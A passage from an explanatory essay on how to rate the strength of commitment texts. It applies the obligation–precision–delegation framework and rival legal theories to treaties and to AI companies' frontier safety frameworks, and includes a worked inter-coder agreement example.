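# Obligation, precision and delegation: rating how strongly a text commits its author, from treaties to AI safety policies

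## Commitment texts and the idea of rating their strength

A commitment text is a document in which its author states what it will or will not do. Treaties between governments are the oldest and best-studied kind. Companies also write commitment texts, such as codes of conduct for their suppliers, climate targets and, since 2023, policies on the dangers of the artificial intelligence they build. These texts differ greatly in how much they constrain their authors. For example, one government may promise to halve its emissions of a named gas by a named year, while another promises to work towards cleaner air. In 2000 a group of political scientists and lawyers set out to describe that difference systematically, as Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues explained in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on law in world politics. Rating a text's strength means placing it on a scale of how much it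 constrains its author, so that a reader can compare two texts, or two versions of the same text, and tell which is stronger.

Such a rating doesn't measure whether the promise is sensible or whether the author keeps it. The first safety policy of the AI company Anthropic, for example, required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In an October 2024 review, which it keeps on its log of policy changes, the company admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The rule was strict enough for three days to count as a breach. The company thought the breach was harmless because the extra time had improved the tests, and it decided that the rule was a poor one because it encouraged rushed work. The next version allowed six months, which is less demanding but is still a definite limit that the company can miss.

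An author can also do more than the text requires. In November 2026, ABC News reported a training delay in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A delay like that is good evidence about the company but very little evidence about its policy, because Anthropic had added a clarification in April 2026 that it stays free to pause whenever it sees fit, whether or not the policy requires it.

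Anyone who scores documents faces these gaps. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies and conceded that a company would score too low if it was more careful in practice than its documents showed. They also worried about scoring a company too high when it doesn't follow its policy. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Their scores also couldn't detect a bad rule that was clearly stated, because a company earns credit for defining a danger level even if it sets that level too high to stop a dangerous model.

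### Treaties, declarations and outside judges

The vocabulary for rating commitments comes from international law. A treaty is a written agreement that states place under international law. Its force rests on the principle of *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, restates this principle: a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties have a legal complaint, even where no court can hear it.

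The principle does not determine how much a treaty requires. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of the United Nations climate convention, which is a treaty like any other but, in their judgement, imposes only vague obligations.

Governments also sign non-binding declarations, which they do not mean to place under law. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after a summit on AI safety in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, quote its statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". A government that ignores a declaration may harm its reputation, but nobody can accuse it of breaking the law. States can later make non-binding texts binding, as Goldstein and colleagues show with voluntary guidelines on pesticides and hazardous chemicals that two United Nations bodies drew up and states later turned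 into treaties. Lawyers loosely call the weaker texts "soft law" and the stronger ones "hard law".

Commitments also differ in who decides what the words mean. If the parties have made no arrangement, each government interprets the text for itself. Under third-party dispute settlement, a court, arbitrator or panel independent of the parties interprets it. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's ban on homosexuals in its armed forces violated the right to privacy. Britain had accepted the European Convention on Human Rights, and with it a court that could overrule Britain's own view of what privacy covered.

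How strong a promise is and whether it is kept are not entirely separate questions. Goldstein and colleagues observe that compliance is hard to define when no authoritative body can apply a rule to a particular case. If the author is the only judge, outsiders may never agree on whether it kept the promise.

### Frontier safety frameworks

That difficulty is acute for a newer kind of text, the frontier safety framework, in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The research organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published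 frameworks by the end of 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Stelling and colleagues name six others that signed in Seoul but had not published one, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Most of these documents rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer took new precautions. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Each threshold is the condition in an if-then commitment. If a model reaches it, the company will put certain safeguards in place. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at "High", and during development for one at "Critical", the next level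 up.

Such a condition was met in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework then called for stronger safeguards.

METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks go further and name conditions for halting a model's release, and that eight name conditions for halting its development.

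No party to a treaty can rewrite it alone, but a company's safety framework has a single author and no counterparty. Anthropic has one of the more elaborate arrangements for interpreting and changing its framework. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". That officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Several people must therefore agree to a change, but the company doesn't need consent from regulators, rivals or the public. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

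Some of those amendments changed the central promise. In the first version, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if rivals do not. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, added in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, readers who took the old text as unbreakable had overrated its strength from the start. That may be true, but the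 mistake was easy to make because the text explicitly promised a pause.

In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its framework, after Astra had come close to the critical threshold in cybersecurity. The rewrite could tighten or loosen the text, but either way OpenAI was editing both the condition and its promised response when the condition was close to being met. A few laws now refer to frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues still describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary.

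### Two clauses about pausing

Two invented sentences will serve as a running example.

- "We will pause development if X."
- "We may consider pausing development where appropriate."

One way to compare them is to ask what the company would have to do to break each one. If X happens and the company continues the work, it has broken its promise to pause. It is hard to think of anything that would break the other statement. "May" permits the company to consider a pause but does not require it to, and "where appropriate" lets the company decide when to do so. A company that never considered a pause would still comply. The statement creates no duty, though it might still do some good, for example by giving a worried employee something to cite in a meeting.

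How strongly the firmer sentence commits the company depends on X. If X is a given score on a named test, an outsider who sees the result can tell whether the condition has been met. If X is "we judge the risk to be unacceptable", the company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, and the two sentences are closer in strength than their verbs suggest.

Real frameworks contain both kinds, sometimes on the same page. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic writes that it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty applies when the company has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Just above that passage, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing"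 even in cases that the appendix's list of scenarios does not cover. This wording suggests more willingness to pause than "may consider", but Anthropic could break the commitment only by failing to consider a pause strongly enough, which outsiders could not observe.

A text can also change from one kind to the other between versions. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework said that its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In the third, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues marked the company down for the change, but acknowledged that a company might soften its public wording while its internal practice stayed the same or improved.

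### How readers turn wording into scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, says that the newest frameworks "have weak teeth". A metaphor like this is hard to check. Social scientists who want a judgment that is easier to check use a procedure called coding. They write a codebook, a set of rules for sorting passages into categories or placing them on a scale. A coder, either a person or software, applies the rules to each passage. If the researchers then combine many scores into one number, usually weighted by importance, the result is an index.

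A codebook for the running example might need one rule: a clause is "firm" if it leaves the author no choice about acting once the condition holds, and "discretionary" otherwise. This rule is easy to apply to the two invented sentences but hard to apply to Anthropic's "will delay as needed." A good codebook includes examples that settle such cases in advance.

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and scored "we may consider" below "we will". Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company also loses points for every recommended practice its framework leaves out, so the scores don't measure only how firm the wording is. Scores also depend a lot on what an index includes. Meta scored 21 per cent in this index and Google DeepMind 20, but in AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also uses evidence from outside the frameworks,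 Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Meta 5.

Before trusting any such number, one would like to know whether a second coder with the same codebook would have produced it. The usual check is to have two people code the same passages separately and compare. Suppose that coders A and B each sort 100 clauses, with these (invented) results:

| | B: firm | B: discretionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
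| A: firm | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: discretionary | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 clauses, which sounds respectable. But most clauses are discretionary in both coders' eyes, so they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, 0.80, and pₑ is the share expected if each coder assigned labels at random, at their own usual rate. Both would say "firm" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both "discretionary" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so pₑ = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these coders are little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The table shows that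 they often disagree about which clauses are firm. At least one of them called 30 clauses firm, but they agreed on only 10 of those.

If B instead marked every clause "discretionary" without reading it, agreement with A would still be 80 per cent. Expected agreement would also be 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, so kappa would fall to zero.

Kappa measures only whether coders are consistent, and two people using the same misguided codebook can be perfectly consistent. It also requires coders to score the text independently. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher gave the first scores on each criterion, two others reviewed them, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This process may well produce better scores than two coders working separately, but it does not yield two independent sets to compare. Stelling and colleagues instead publish the quotation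 and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so that a sceptic can redo any of them.

Anyone writing a codebook has to decide first what to look for, and scholars hold three positions on this. The first is that a text's strength lies on three separate scales: how far it obliges its author, how precisely it is worded, and how much authority it gives to third parties. The second is that a text is either legally binding or not, and that how much it demands of its author is a separate matter. The third is that rules bind when the people subject to them regard them as legitimate and act on them, whatever their legal form.

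## The view that legal strength lies on three separate scales

The idea of three scales comes from the journal issue that Goldstein and colleagues introduced. Its main statement is an article by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal, who wanted a concept of law that political scientists and lawyers could share. Many political scientists counted rules as law only if a sovereign could enforce them by coercion. Almost no international institution passes that test, so they had largely disregarded international law. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, dropped the test and looked at three features of the rules instead:

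- **Obligation:** the rule legally binds an actor, so that others may judge its conduct by the rules, procedures and arguments of international law, and often of domestic law too.
- **Precision:** the rule defines unambiguously the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
- **Delegation:** third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

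"Legalization" is their word for how far an institution has obligation, precision and delegation. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A United States statute that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three: it binds residents, it states the limit, and courts and agencies interpret and enforce it. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone else. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) point out in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that the lawyer Alan Boyle used the same three attributes at almost the same time as this group.

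Abbott and colleagues drew part of their scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart divided a legal system into primary rules, which tell people what to do or not do, and secondary rules, which cover what counts as law (recognition), how to alter the law (change) and how to decide whether someone has broken it (adjudication). In a company's safety policy, a promise to test models is like a primary rule, and a clause on who may amend the policy is like a secondary one. Precision and obligation both describe primary rules, but obligation also draws on secondary rules, because a treaty binds only under wider rules about what makes treaties binding. Delegation involves all three types of secondary rule, since a court has to identify the law, apply it and sometimes develop it.

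Hart thought that international law resembled a primitive system with only primary rules. Abbott and colleagues avoided that debate and borrowed his terms by analogy. Ku and Diehl (2009), in *International Law*, think the analogy needs adjusting, because Hart treated secondary rules as dependent on primary ones. In international law, secondary rules often come first. For example, states have extensive rules about how treaties work and relatively few about the use of force.

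### Obligation

Many other legal rules apply to a binding commitment. A state that breaks one is responsible even if no official intended the breach. An injured state can complain through diplomacy, or through any dispute procedure that the offender has accepted, and claim reparation, which means restoration of what it lost or, failing that, money or an apology. If it gets nothing, it may retaliate within limits, for instance by withdrawing equivalent trade concessions. The accused state may raise recognised defences, such as necessity, or argue that conditions have changed so much that the agreement no longer binds. It has to argue about the text, its purpose and history, the permitted exceptions and the facts, and may not simply reply that the rule no longer suits its interests.

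A non-binding declaration brings none of this machinery. Abbott and colleagues left open whether this makes much practical difference when no court is involved. As evidence that it does, they noted that states take great care over how they frame agreements, but that is better evidence of what governments believe about legal form than of its actual effects.

They arranged the degrees of obligation on a ladder of six rungs, shown here from strongest to weakest with examples from their discussion.

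| Rung | Example |
|---|---|
| Unconditional duty, with clear signs of intent to be legally bound | A diplomatic mission's archives "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be" (Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations) |
| Political treaty with unstated conditions | A formally binding treaty that states do not expect each other to observe if interests change |
| Reservations, contingent duties and escape clauses | The 1994 climate convention, under which parties act only after considering their own development priorities |
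| Hortatory duties, which urge more than they require | A duty on members of the International Monetary Fund to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies |
| Norms from bodies without power to make law; recommendations and guidelines | Declarations of the United Nations General Assembly |
| Express denial of any intent to be bound | The 1992 forest principles, which have "Non-Legally Binding" in their title |

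The ladder combines legal status with firmness of wording and gives status more weight. A General Assembly declaration that states an apparently unconditional duty may still rank below a promise to "endeavor" in the International Monetary Fund's articles, because the articles are a treaty and the Assembly has no formal legislative power. Likewise, a company's statement that "We will pause development if X" would rank low, despite its firm verb, if the company didn't intend it to be legally binding.

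A reluctant state may end up bound even if it agrees only to non-binding declarations. These can shape what governments do and expect of one another, and over time that practice may become customary law, which binds without a treaty. Abbott and colleagues note that the legal effect of such declarations is hotly contested in many fields.

The upper half of the ladder is harder to interpret. A footnote in "The Concept of Legalization" defines what is being measured as whether states accept a rule as binding or not, which sounds more like a yes-or-no question than a matter of degree. The top three rungs differ only in how many conditions and ways out surround a duty that binds anyway. Critics who say that bindingness has no degrees can point to this. The ways out also differ in how much they leave to the state's own judgment. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict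 some rights in an emergency, but it defines the exception quite precisely and a court supervises its use. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if that party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Precision

A precise rule leaves little room for reasonable disagreement about what it requires in a given situation. The highest of the five levels of precision contains determinate rules, which raise only narrow questions of interpretation. The second contains rules that raise substantial but limited questions, and the third contains rules that leave broad areas of discretion. The fourth contains "standards", which have meaning only in relation to particular situations. The lowest contains provisions so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies.

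Many treaty provisions belong on the lower rungs. A labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards". The nuclear non-proliferation treaty calls on states to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith". Abbott and colleagues don't assign each example to a rung, and it would be hard to say whether "high labor standards" belongs on the third, fourth or fifth. They also expect a set of rules to be consistent, since two clear rules that contradict each other give no clear instruction. Precise agreements are often long and detailed, but their length isn't what makes them precise.

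Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when someone decides what is acceptable. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, because a legislature decides before anyone drives. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards, considering the road, the weather and the driver. A standard can take account of circumstances that no drafter foresaw, but it is somewhat less predictable. The founders of the European Economic Community used both in their competition law. They banned price-fixing agreements outright because they could identify that abuse in advance. For abuses they could not anticipate, they banned agreements that distort competition and left the European Court to decide which ones did.

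Precision can also be evidence of obligation. The US State Department's manual treats vague wording that sets no test of performance as a common sign that the parties did not mean to bind themselves in law. A reader who rates such a clause low on precision may therefore have reason to rate it low on obligation too. But precise wording can accompany low obligation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used precise language in its guidelines for multinational companies to make sure that they would not be binding.

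### Delegation

Abbott and colleagues split delegation into two ladders, one for settling disputes and one for making and implementing rules.

The top rung of the dispute ladder is courts with general jurisdiction that issue binding decisions, hear cases from private parties and may fill gaps in the rules. Domestic courts can hear cases too. The second rung is courts with narrower powers, or powers that depend on the parties' consent. Binding arbitration is third, and an example is the tribunal that handled claims between the United States and Iran. Non-binding arbitration is fourth. The world trade system used it before 1995, and the losing side could reject the result. Conciliation and mediation are weaker still, since the outsider only helps the parties reach their own agreement. The last two rungs are bargaining within an institution and plain political bargaining.

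Reasons matter more higher up this ladder. A mediator may broker any deal both sides will accept, but a judge has to justify a decision with reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position. The judge therefore cannot openly favour a party because it is stronger.

The rule-making ladder has binding regulations and central enforcement at the top. The second rung is regulations that need states' consent or let them opt out. Most rules drafted by the European Commission fall about here, as they usually need the assent of member states. The third rung covers binding internal policies, and institutions that authorise others to punish violations. World Trade Organization panels, for instance, authorise the winning state to withdraw concessions rather than imposing penalties themselves, as Shaffer and Pollack explain. Coordination standards, such as technical rules for civil aviation, are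 fourth. The fifth rung covers bodies that draft treaties for states to consider, or that monitor states and publish what they find. Bodies that make recommendations and monitor in confidence are sixth. Only general statements of principle and a forum for negotiation rank lower.

A text's legal strength can depend on another document. The World Bank's own policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples become legally binding on a borrower when the bank puts them into a loan agreement. The bank's Inspection Panel then supervises compliance, often after complaints from private parties.

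### Vague rules and the people who read them

Gruchalla-Wesierski, in *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, had already defined soft law by the relatively large discretion it leaves to the party it binds. This is a fair description of most vague international rules because, as Abbott and colleagues explain, few international courts or agencies have authority over any given rule, so the states it governs usually interpret it themselves. There is also no world legislature to overturn a self-serving reading. A government that has promised "high labor standards" can therefore decide that the standards in its existing factories are already high.

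A government that wants to keep its freedom of action normally prefers vague wording, but if someone else has authority to interpret the rule, vagueness gives that interpreter more power. At the 1998 Rome conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to avoid giving the court broad authority.

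A company's promise to pause development "if the risk is unacceptable" constrains managers very little if they judge the risk themselves. If an outside panel decides and the company must obey, the same promise could stop a project that every manager wants to continue. A reader who scored only precision would give the promise the same low mark in both cases. The three scales are independent in that a drafter can combine any levels, but the practical effect of low precision depends on delegation.

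Even without an outside interpreter, a vague rule occasionally constrains people more than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues borrow an example from the legal scholar Fred Schauer. If drivers on a road normally go 50 miles per hour, a speed limit of 55 won't slow them down. A sign reading "drive slowly" will bring them down to 40 if they understand "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed.

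The example assumes that drivers interpret the sign in good faith and that the precise rule is lax. A limit of 35 that drivers obeyed would constrain them more than either the sign or the lax rule. So the example shows that precision differs from strictness, but it gives little reason to prefer vague promises. Abbott and colleagues themselves expect that, for most rules that require or forbid something, general wording will invite self-interested interpretation unless the parties have delegated the job of interpreting. They add that drafters can use precision to weaken a rule by spelling out exceptions and loopholes.

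### Eight combinations and a rough order

If each scale has only two values, high and low, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. Abbott and colleagues listed them roughly from most to least legalized:

| Row | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property; European human rights convention |
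| II | High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| III | High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| IV | Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, a 1992 plan for sustainable development |
| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| VI | Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank; Europe's High Commissioner on National Minorities |
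| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Spheres of influence; balance of power |

The order gives most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision, so imprecise European competition law ranks above the precise Montreal Protocol. "The Concept of Legalization" treats many arrangements in row II as virtually equal to those in row I, because courts and regulators can make a vague rule precise over time, as they did with the competition rules. A precise treaty that lacks a court has no comparable way to gain one.

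They attached no numbers to these weights, but an invented scoring scheme shows how the weights affect the order of the rows. If high obligation earns 4 points, high delegation 3 and high precision 2, and "moderate" counts as high for now, the rows score 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, which reproduces the order of the table. If high obligation earns 6 points instead, more than the other two combined, the Vienna Convention in row V rises to 6 and overtakes Agenda 21 in row IV, which stays at 5. The order changes even though both schemes weigh obligation most, delegation next and precision least.

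An alternative scoring keeps the original points but gives only half credit for moderate delegation. Row IV then drops to 3.5, below row V at 4, and row VI drops to 1.5, below row VII at 2. Abbott and colleagues themselves doubt these two comparisons. They write that the Vienna Convention might be more legalized than Agenda 21 in some settings, and that one could reasonably rank the Helsinki Final Act above the High Commissioner on National Minorities. Both doubts stem from the delegation column. Truly high delegation, such as judicial authority, almost never accompanies low obligation, so Abbott and colleagues had to fill those rows with administrative bodies whose powers are only moderate. They therefore ask readers to treat the table as indicative, not as a strict ranking.

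Rating precision only as high or low hides differences of degree, as the Helsinki Final Act shows. Thirty-five states signed it in 1975 to ease relations between the Cold War blocs, and they denied it legal force by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. Abbott and colleagues call it "moderately precise" in their discussion, but the table has no middle value, so its precision is listed as high.

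The low weight on precision also fits poorly with the article's argument that precision matters especially in international affairs, because courts are scarce and states interpret their own duties. Precision may well deserve the least weight where a court can supply the detail a text lacks. Where no such body exists, a vague rule stays vague, and someone comparing such texts would have reason to give precision more weight than the table does.

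### The ozone regime from 1985 to 1987

Agreements can move between rows. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer belongs in row V. It was a binding treaty, but it expressed most of its commitments as generalities or exhortations, and no independent body had authority over them. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed binding rules. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992) lists controls on producing and consuming ozone-depleting substances, limits on trade with countries outside the agreement, concessions for developing countries, and a procedure for reviewing the controls. The protocol belongs in row III because the parties still delegated no significant authority for implementing these rules.

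In the table, then, only precision changed from Vienna to Montreal. The Vienna text counts as high on obligation there because the document as a whole is a treaty. But the more detailed obligation ladder puts hortatory duties on its fourth rung, so much of the text would not score high if a reader rated it clause by clause. Rated this way, the move to Montreal also raised obligation, since firm duties replaced exhortation.

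Governments began with a vague treaty, though they could have written a precise declaration without legal force. *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (2008), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, suggests a partial explanation: states would rather strengthen a commitment by making it more formal than by making it more exact. But it doesn't explain why they would prefer this. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) gives a likelier reason, at least in this case. When negotiations started, governments did not know whether harm was occurring, how much there was, or what preventing it would cost, so it was hard to agree on exact limits. The convention and its later additions let them adapt as the science developed.

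By 2000 the protocol had 170 parties, and some countries had phased out whole classes of chemicals. The protocol had also gained a procedure for dealing with states that failed to comply. Abbott and colleagues judged that the procedure fell short of third-party dispute settlement but seemed to have had some effect on behaviour.

### Why states choose softer forms

Two of the five authors, Abbott and Snidal, wrote a companion article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, on why states choose one combination over another. To include a middle value, they used a capital letter for a high level, a small letter for a moderate level and a dash for a low one. An agreement marked {O,P,D} is high on obligation, precision and delegation. Three values on each of the three scales give 27 combinations, and the eight rows of the original table correspond to those that use only capitals and dashes.

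For delegation, a body is rated D if it can decide disputes or has independent administrative power. It is rated d if it gathers substantial information, monitors states or offers non-binding arbitration. A dash means that delegation is low but not necessarily absent, so a consultative body that helps governments bargain is still rated with a dash. In this notation, the Vienna Convention is {O,-,-} and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is {O,P,-}. The protocol's later compliance procedure would probably raise its rating to {O,P,d}, but the table of highs and lows cannot show that change.

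Abbott and Snidal define hard law as legally binding obligations that are precise, or that adjudication or detailed regulations can make precise, and that delegate authority to interpret and implement them. Soft law covers any arrangement that is weaker in obligation, precision or delegation. It therefore includes both the Montreal Protocol, which the five-author article describes as still "quite hard", and declarations that bind nobody. A reader learns little from the label "soft" without knowing which of the three is weak.

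Breaking hard law brings heavier legal penalties and does more damage to a state's reputation, so other states have more reason to believe its promises. Domestic groups can sometimes use hard law against their own government, and a court or agency can settle questions that the drafters left open. According to Abbott and Snidal, states tend to choose hard law when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and damaging.

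But a government will bargain hard over every word that it expects a court to enforce. Abbott and Snidal argue that softer forms are easier to agree on, particularly when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain or a legislature might refuse to ratify. Softer forms also intrude less on sovereignty, let states learn before committing themselves further, as in the ozone talks, and make compromise easier between governments that want different things. A soft agreement may be a step towards a harder one, but Abbott and Snidal think it is often preferable in its own right. Another article in the same journal issue argues that more legalized trade rules can make it harder for governments to keep trade open.

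Shaffer and Pollack adopted these definitions because the definitions suit negotiators, who can make an agreement more or less binding in practice by adjusting its terms. They concede that a judge reading the finished text has to decide whether it is legally binding.

Abbott and Snidal explain why negotiators may prefer soft law, but this doesn't mean that soft law serves the people who rely on the resulting promise well. Their argument is also weaker when a text has a single author. A company writing its own safety policy has no foreign government to persuade and no ratification vote to win, so it avoids much less bargaining by being vague. Uncertainty about the technology is still a good reason for flexible wording.

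### What the scales leave out

Abbott and colleagues state that none of the three dimensions "can be fully operationalized", meaning that no procedure can measure everything they mean by obligation, precision or delegation. Their ladders list indicators but give no rules for deciding borderline cases. They thought precision was especially hard to measure except roughly, and criticised an earlier scholar, John King Gamble, for using a four-point scale of "concreteness" without describing the points, as their own ladder does. Abbott and Snidal also developed no formal coding criteria, because they considered their examples only illustrations, so later researchers had to write their own.

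Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the scales so that researchers could ask whether more legalized rules lead to better compliance. If a high score required states to comply, the answer would be yes by definition. Even on the delegation scale, which might seem closest to enforcement, a court with full authority to decide a case scores high whether or not governments carry out its judgments. For the same reason, the success of the ozone regime doesn't affect its place in the table.

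"The Concept of Legalization" also leaves out how much a rule demands. It notes that a conference declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty or a domestic statute and differ from both only in legalization. Conversely, two treaties could match on obligation, precision and delegation while one requires governments to close half their factories and the other requires only what they were already doing.

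## The view that legal form is yes or no and depth is a separate matter

Some lawyers reject the first of the three scales, obligation, because they think a text either binds its author in law or doesn't. When a binding promise seems weak, the reason is most often that it requires little. Alkan Olsson, in *Four Competing Approaches to International Soft Law*, counts this rejection of soft law among the four main positions on the subject.

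### Law or not law

Prosper Weil, a French lawyer, argued in 1983 that an obligation must cross a threshold to count as law. Many of his colleagues had begun to treat declarations and resolutions as a lesser grade of law. For Weil, a state whose obligation crosses the threshold owes a duty that others can invoke before a court, and a breach makes the state responsible. A text below the threshold creates no such duty, however solemn it is. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, quotes him as saying that obligations below the threshold are "simply not law at all". Weil would have kept the term "soft law" for rules that are imprecise and not very compelling.

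Jan Klabbers, another international lawyer, drew on David Hume's remark that half rights and half obligations seem natural in ordinary life but are absurd in law. Klabbers accepted that legal rules differ in many ways, such as breadth, exactness and seriousness, but argued that one can't be more binding than another. A contract to sell a shipyard has far greater consequences than a contract to sell a bicycle, but a judge who has to decide whether either is a contract can answer only yes or no.

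Court rulings are good evidence for this view, because courts don't find states partly bound. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, reports that Klabbers reviewed the cases in which judges had supposedly applied soft law and concluded that they hadn't. Raustiala also draws a comparison with domestic law, citing an American statute that requires the government to use "all practicable means" to improve its environmental programmes. The requirement is vague and leaves a lot of discretion, but it is still law. Constitutions also contain duties that no court is likely to enforce, and nobody calls those duties soft.

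It can still be hard to tell whether a text is legally binding. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held that notes each had exchanged with Saudi Arabia made a treaty between Qatar and Bahrain. Raustiala regards such cases as very rare, but they suggest a mistake that scorers could make. Someone unsure whether a text is binding might give it a middling score, which would confuse an even chance that the author is fully bound with a partial obligation.

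Goldmann objects that some binding treaties are too vague to guide a government's conduct or make it responsible for anything, and so questions defining law by a difference that may have little effect. Part of the answer is that governments choose legal form carefully, as Abbott and colleagues also noted. Raustiala (2008), in *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, suggests that one reason for this care is domestic, since a binding agreement often needs a legislature's approval. By one count cited in his earlier article, about a quarter of the global treaties sent to the United States Senate between 1993 and 2000 failed there.

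That answer works for states, but legally binding form matters to a company with a safety policy only if a court or regulator would enforce the text.

### Legality, substance and structure

Raustiala's 2005 article replaces the distinction between soft and hard law with three properties of an agreement. Legality is whether the agreement is binding, in which case he calls it a "contract", or non-binding, in which case he calls it a "pledge". Substance is how much change it requires, and structure is its provisions for monitoring the parties and punishing breaches. Legality is the only one of the three that doesn't come in degrees. The Helsinki Final Act is a pledge, and so is the Plaza Accord of 1985, in which the finance ministers and central bankers of five countries agreed to lower the value of the dollar.

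He objects that writers use the term "soft law" for a defect in any of these properties. Some mean an agreement without legal force. Others mean a clause in a binding treaty that is worded more as encouragement than as a requirement, and still others mean a commitment that nobody can enforce. These problems have different remedies. A government could fix the first by ratifying the same words as a treaty, but ratification would not strengthen the wording of a weak clause.

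Under this scheme, the two sentences about pausing development have the same legal form if both appear in one company's policy. They differ in substance, because "We will pause" could make the company give up a product, while "We may consider pausing" requires nothing of it. A weak verb therefore still lowers a text's rating, but for substance rather than legal form.

Raustiala deliberately leaves precision out. He argues that a precise rule isn't better in itself, and that the importance of precision depends heavily on the structure of review, especially where an institution has the job of clarifying vague standards later. This argument is weaker for texts that no outside body interprets. The same is true of the reason Abbott and colleagues give precision a low weight. Anyone who applies Raustiala's scheme to such texts will have to add precision before judging how demanding they are.

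### Depth and what good compliance shows

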